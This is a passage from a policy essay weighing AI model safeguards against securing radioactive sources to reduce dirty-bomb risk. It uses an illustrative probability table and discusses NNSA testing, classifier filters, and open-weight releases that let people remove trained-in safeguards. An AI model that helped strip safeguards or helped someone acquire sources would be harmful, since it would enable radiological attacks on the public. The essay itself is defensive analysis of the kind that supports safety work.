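Relations seem to have improved since then. According to its *Partnerships* page, Anthropic in October 2026 announced an agreement to supply Claude across the federal government and committed $150 million to a federal science programme. It is unclear from these announcements what happened to the work with NNSA, and there appears to be no public statement about whether the agency still tests Anthropic's models or updates its list.

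Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without NNSA. NNSA's testing is harder to replace, because Anthropic relied on the agency for all its radiological and nuclear tests. If NNSA has stopped, there may be nobody testing whether one of the most capable families of AI models can help with radiological weapons. OpenAI's plan for managing this risk also depends on consulting the US government. A political dispute could therefore remove a safeguard even if nobody has decided that the risk has fallen.

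### Securing sources or restricting models

If radioactive material is the binding barrier, protecting it should usually reduce the risk more than filtering a model's answers. The product model allows a simple comparison. Suppose AI raises the chances of success at planning, handling and dispersing from 50%, 60% and 60% in the earlier invented example to 70% each, and leaves the chance of obtaining a source at 2%. The table shows what different measures would then achieve.

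| Measure | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69% |
| Safeguards remove AI's help for half of attackers | 0.52% |
| Safeguards remove AI's help for all attackers | 0.36% |
| Better security halves the chance of obtaining a source | 0.34% |
| Full model safeguards and better security | 0.18% |

Perfect model safeguards can only return the risk to what it was without AI. If AI multiplies the chance of success by u, they can reduce the risk by at most

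1 − 1/u

In the example, u is about 1.9, so the largest possible reduction is about 48%. Source security has no such limit. It also works against attackers who never use AI and those whose model has no safeguards. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt considered it the most cost-effective defence.

Better locks don't stop people who already have a source, such as an insider with legitimate access or someone who finds lost material. A model could help them with the barriers that remain, so restricting the model may be one of the few safeguards left, though such people are probably rare.

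Removing a source is better than guarding it if there is a good alternative. An X-ray machine can replace a radioactive source for some uses, and it contains nothing that a thief could use to contaminate a city. In 2018 Congress set NNSA a goal for the end of 2027: replacing one common type of medical device that contains a high-activity source. But not every use has a practical substitute, and removing a source can also be dangerous, as the 2019 accident showed.

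### The case for doing both

The main argument for extending model safeguards to radiological weapons is that it would be cheap, because the large developers already run filters for other weapons. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include real-time classifiers, vetting for users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways past the safeguards. Adding radiological weapons to such a system should cost far less than building it did. Replacing equipment in thousands of hospitals and companies costs much more and takes years. There seems to be no published comparison of what each approach achieves for the money, so even a filter with a small effect may be worth its cost.

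Testing whether a filter works costs more than adding one. Gupta and colleagues needed 120 participants and a panel of specialists for the radiological part of their study alone. Without such a test, a company would not know how much its filter had reduced the risk, or how many doctors and engineers it had inconvenienced.

Another reason to restrict models is that a safeguard in a widely used chatbot applies to its users in every country at once. A government can secure sources on its own territory, but it needs the cooperation of other states to protect those abroad, and some have far weaker controls. This uneven security also strengthens the case for spending on securing sources, because money achieves the most where protection is worst, as in the earlier example of 100 sites. NNSA already does some of this work abroad, including in Guatemala.

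Openly released models are the most serious problem for anyone who relies on filtering. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and alter the model on their own computer. Google warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. Monitoring also fails, because no company sees the conversation. If half of all plotters used such a model, even perfect safeguards on all other models would remove only half of AI's contribution, as in the second row of the table.

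One company's decision can also weaken the others' safeguards. When Google judges whether a model is safe to release, it considers whether similar models with weaker protection are already public, because its own release would then add little risk. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but together they let the least careful developer set the standard. Anthropic makes a related point, and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

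Safeguards on the leading commercial models still have some value, because plotters often use whatever tool is most convenient and many lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves. But the protection lasts only as long as openly available models give noticeably worse help. That may not be long for dirty bombs, which are simple enough that a plotter does not need the most advanced model to correct common mistakes. Better security for radioactive sources would remain useful however capable those models became.

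The security of radioactive sources in the United States is not clearly improving. The NRC has proposed relaxing some of its rules for the most dangerous sources, and it has not yet added security features to the kind of licence that GAO's investigators forged. These decisions could easily matter more than whether an AI company lists radiological weapons in its framework. They also affect the companies' risk estimates, because a model's help with planning becomes more dangerous if sources become easier to get.

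AI companies can still help protect the barrier that most limits attackers, which is obtaining a radioactive source. Help with obtaining one might look more like fraud than weapons science, and filters for dangerous technical knowledge are not designed to catch fraud. OpenAI's biological tests already include acquisition as one of five stages in creating a threat. A radiological version, graded by regulators and source-security specialists, could measure whether a model makes acquisition more likely to succeed. The results would also show regulators which of their checks most need strengthening.
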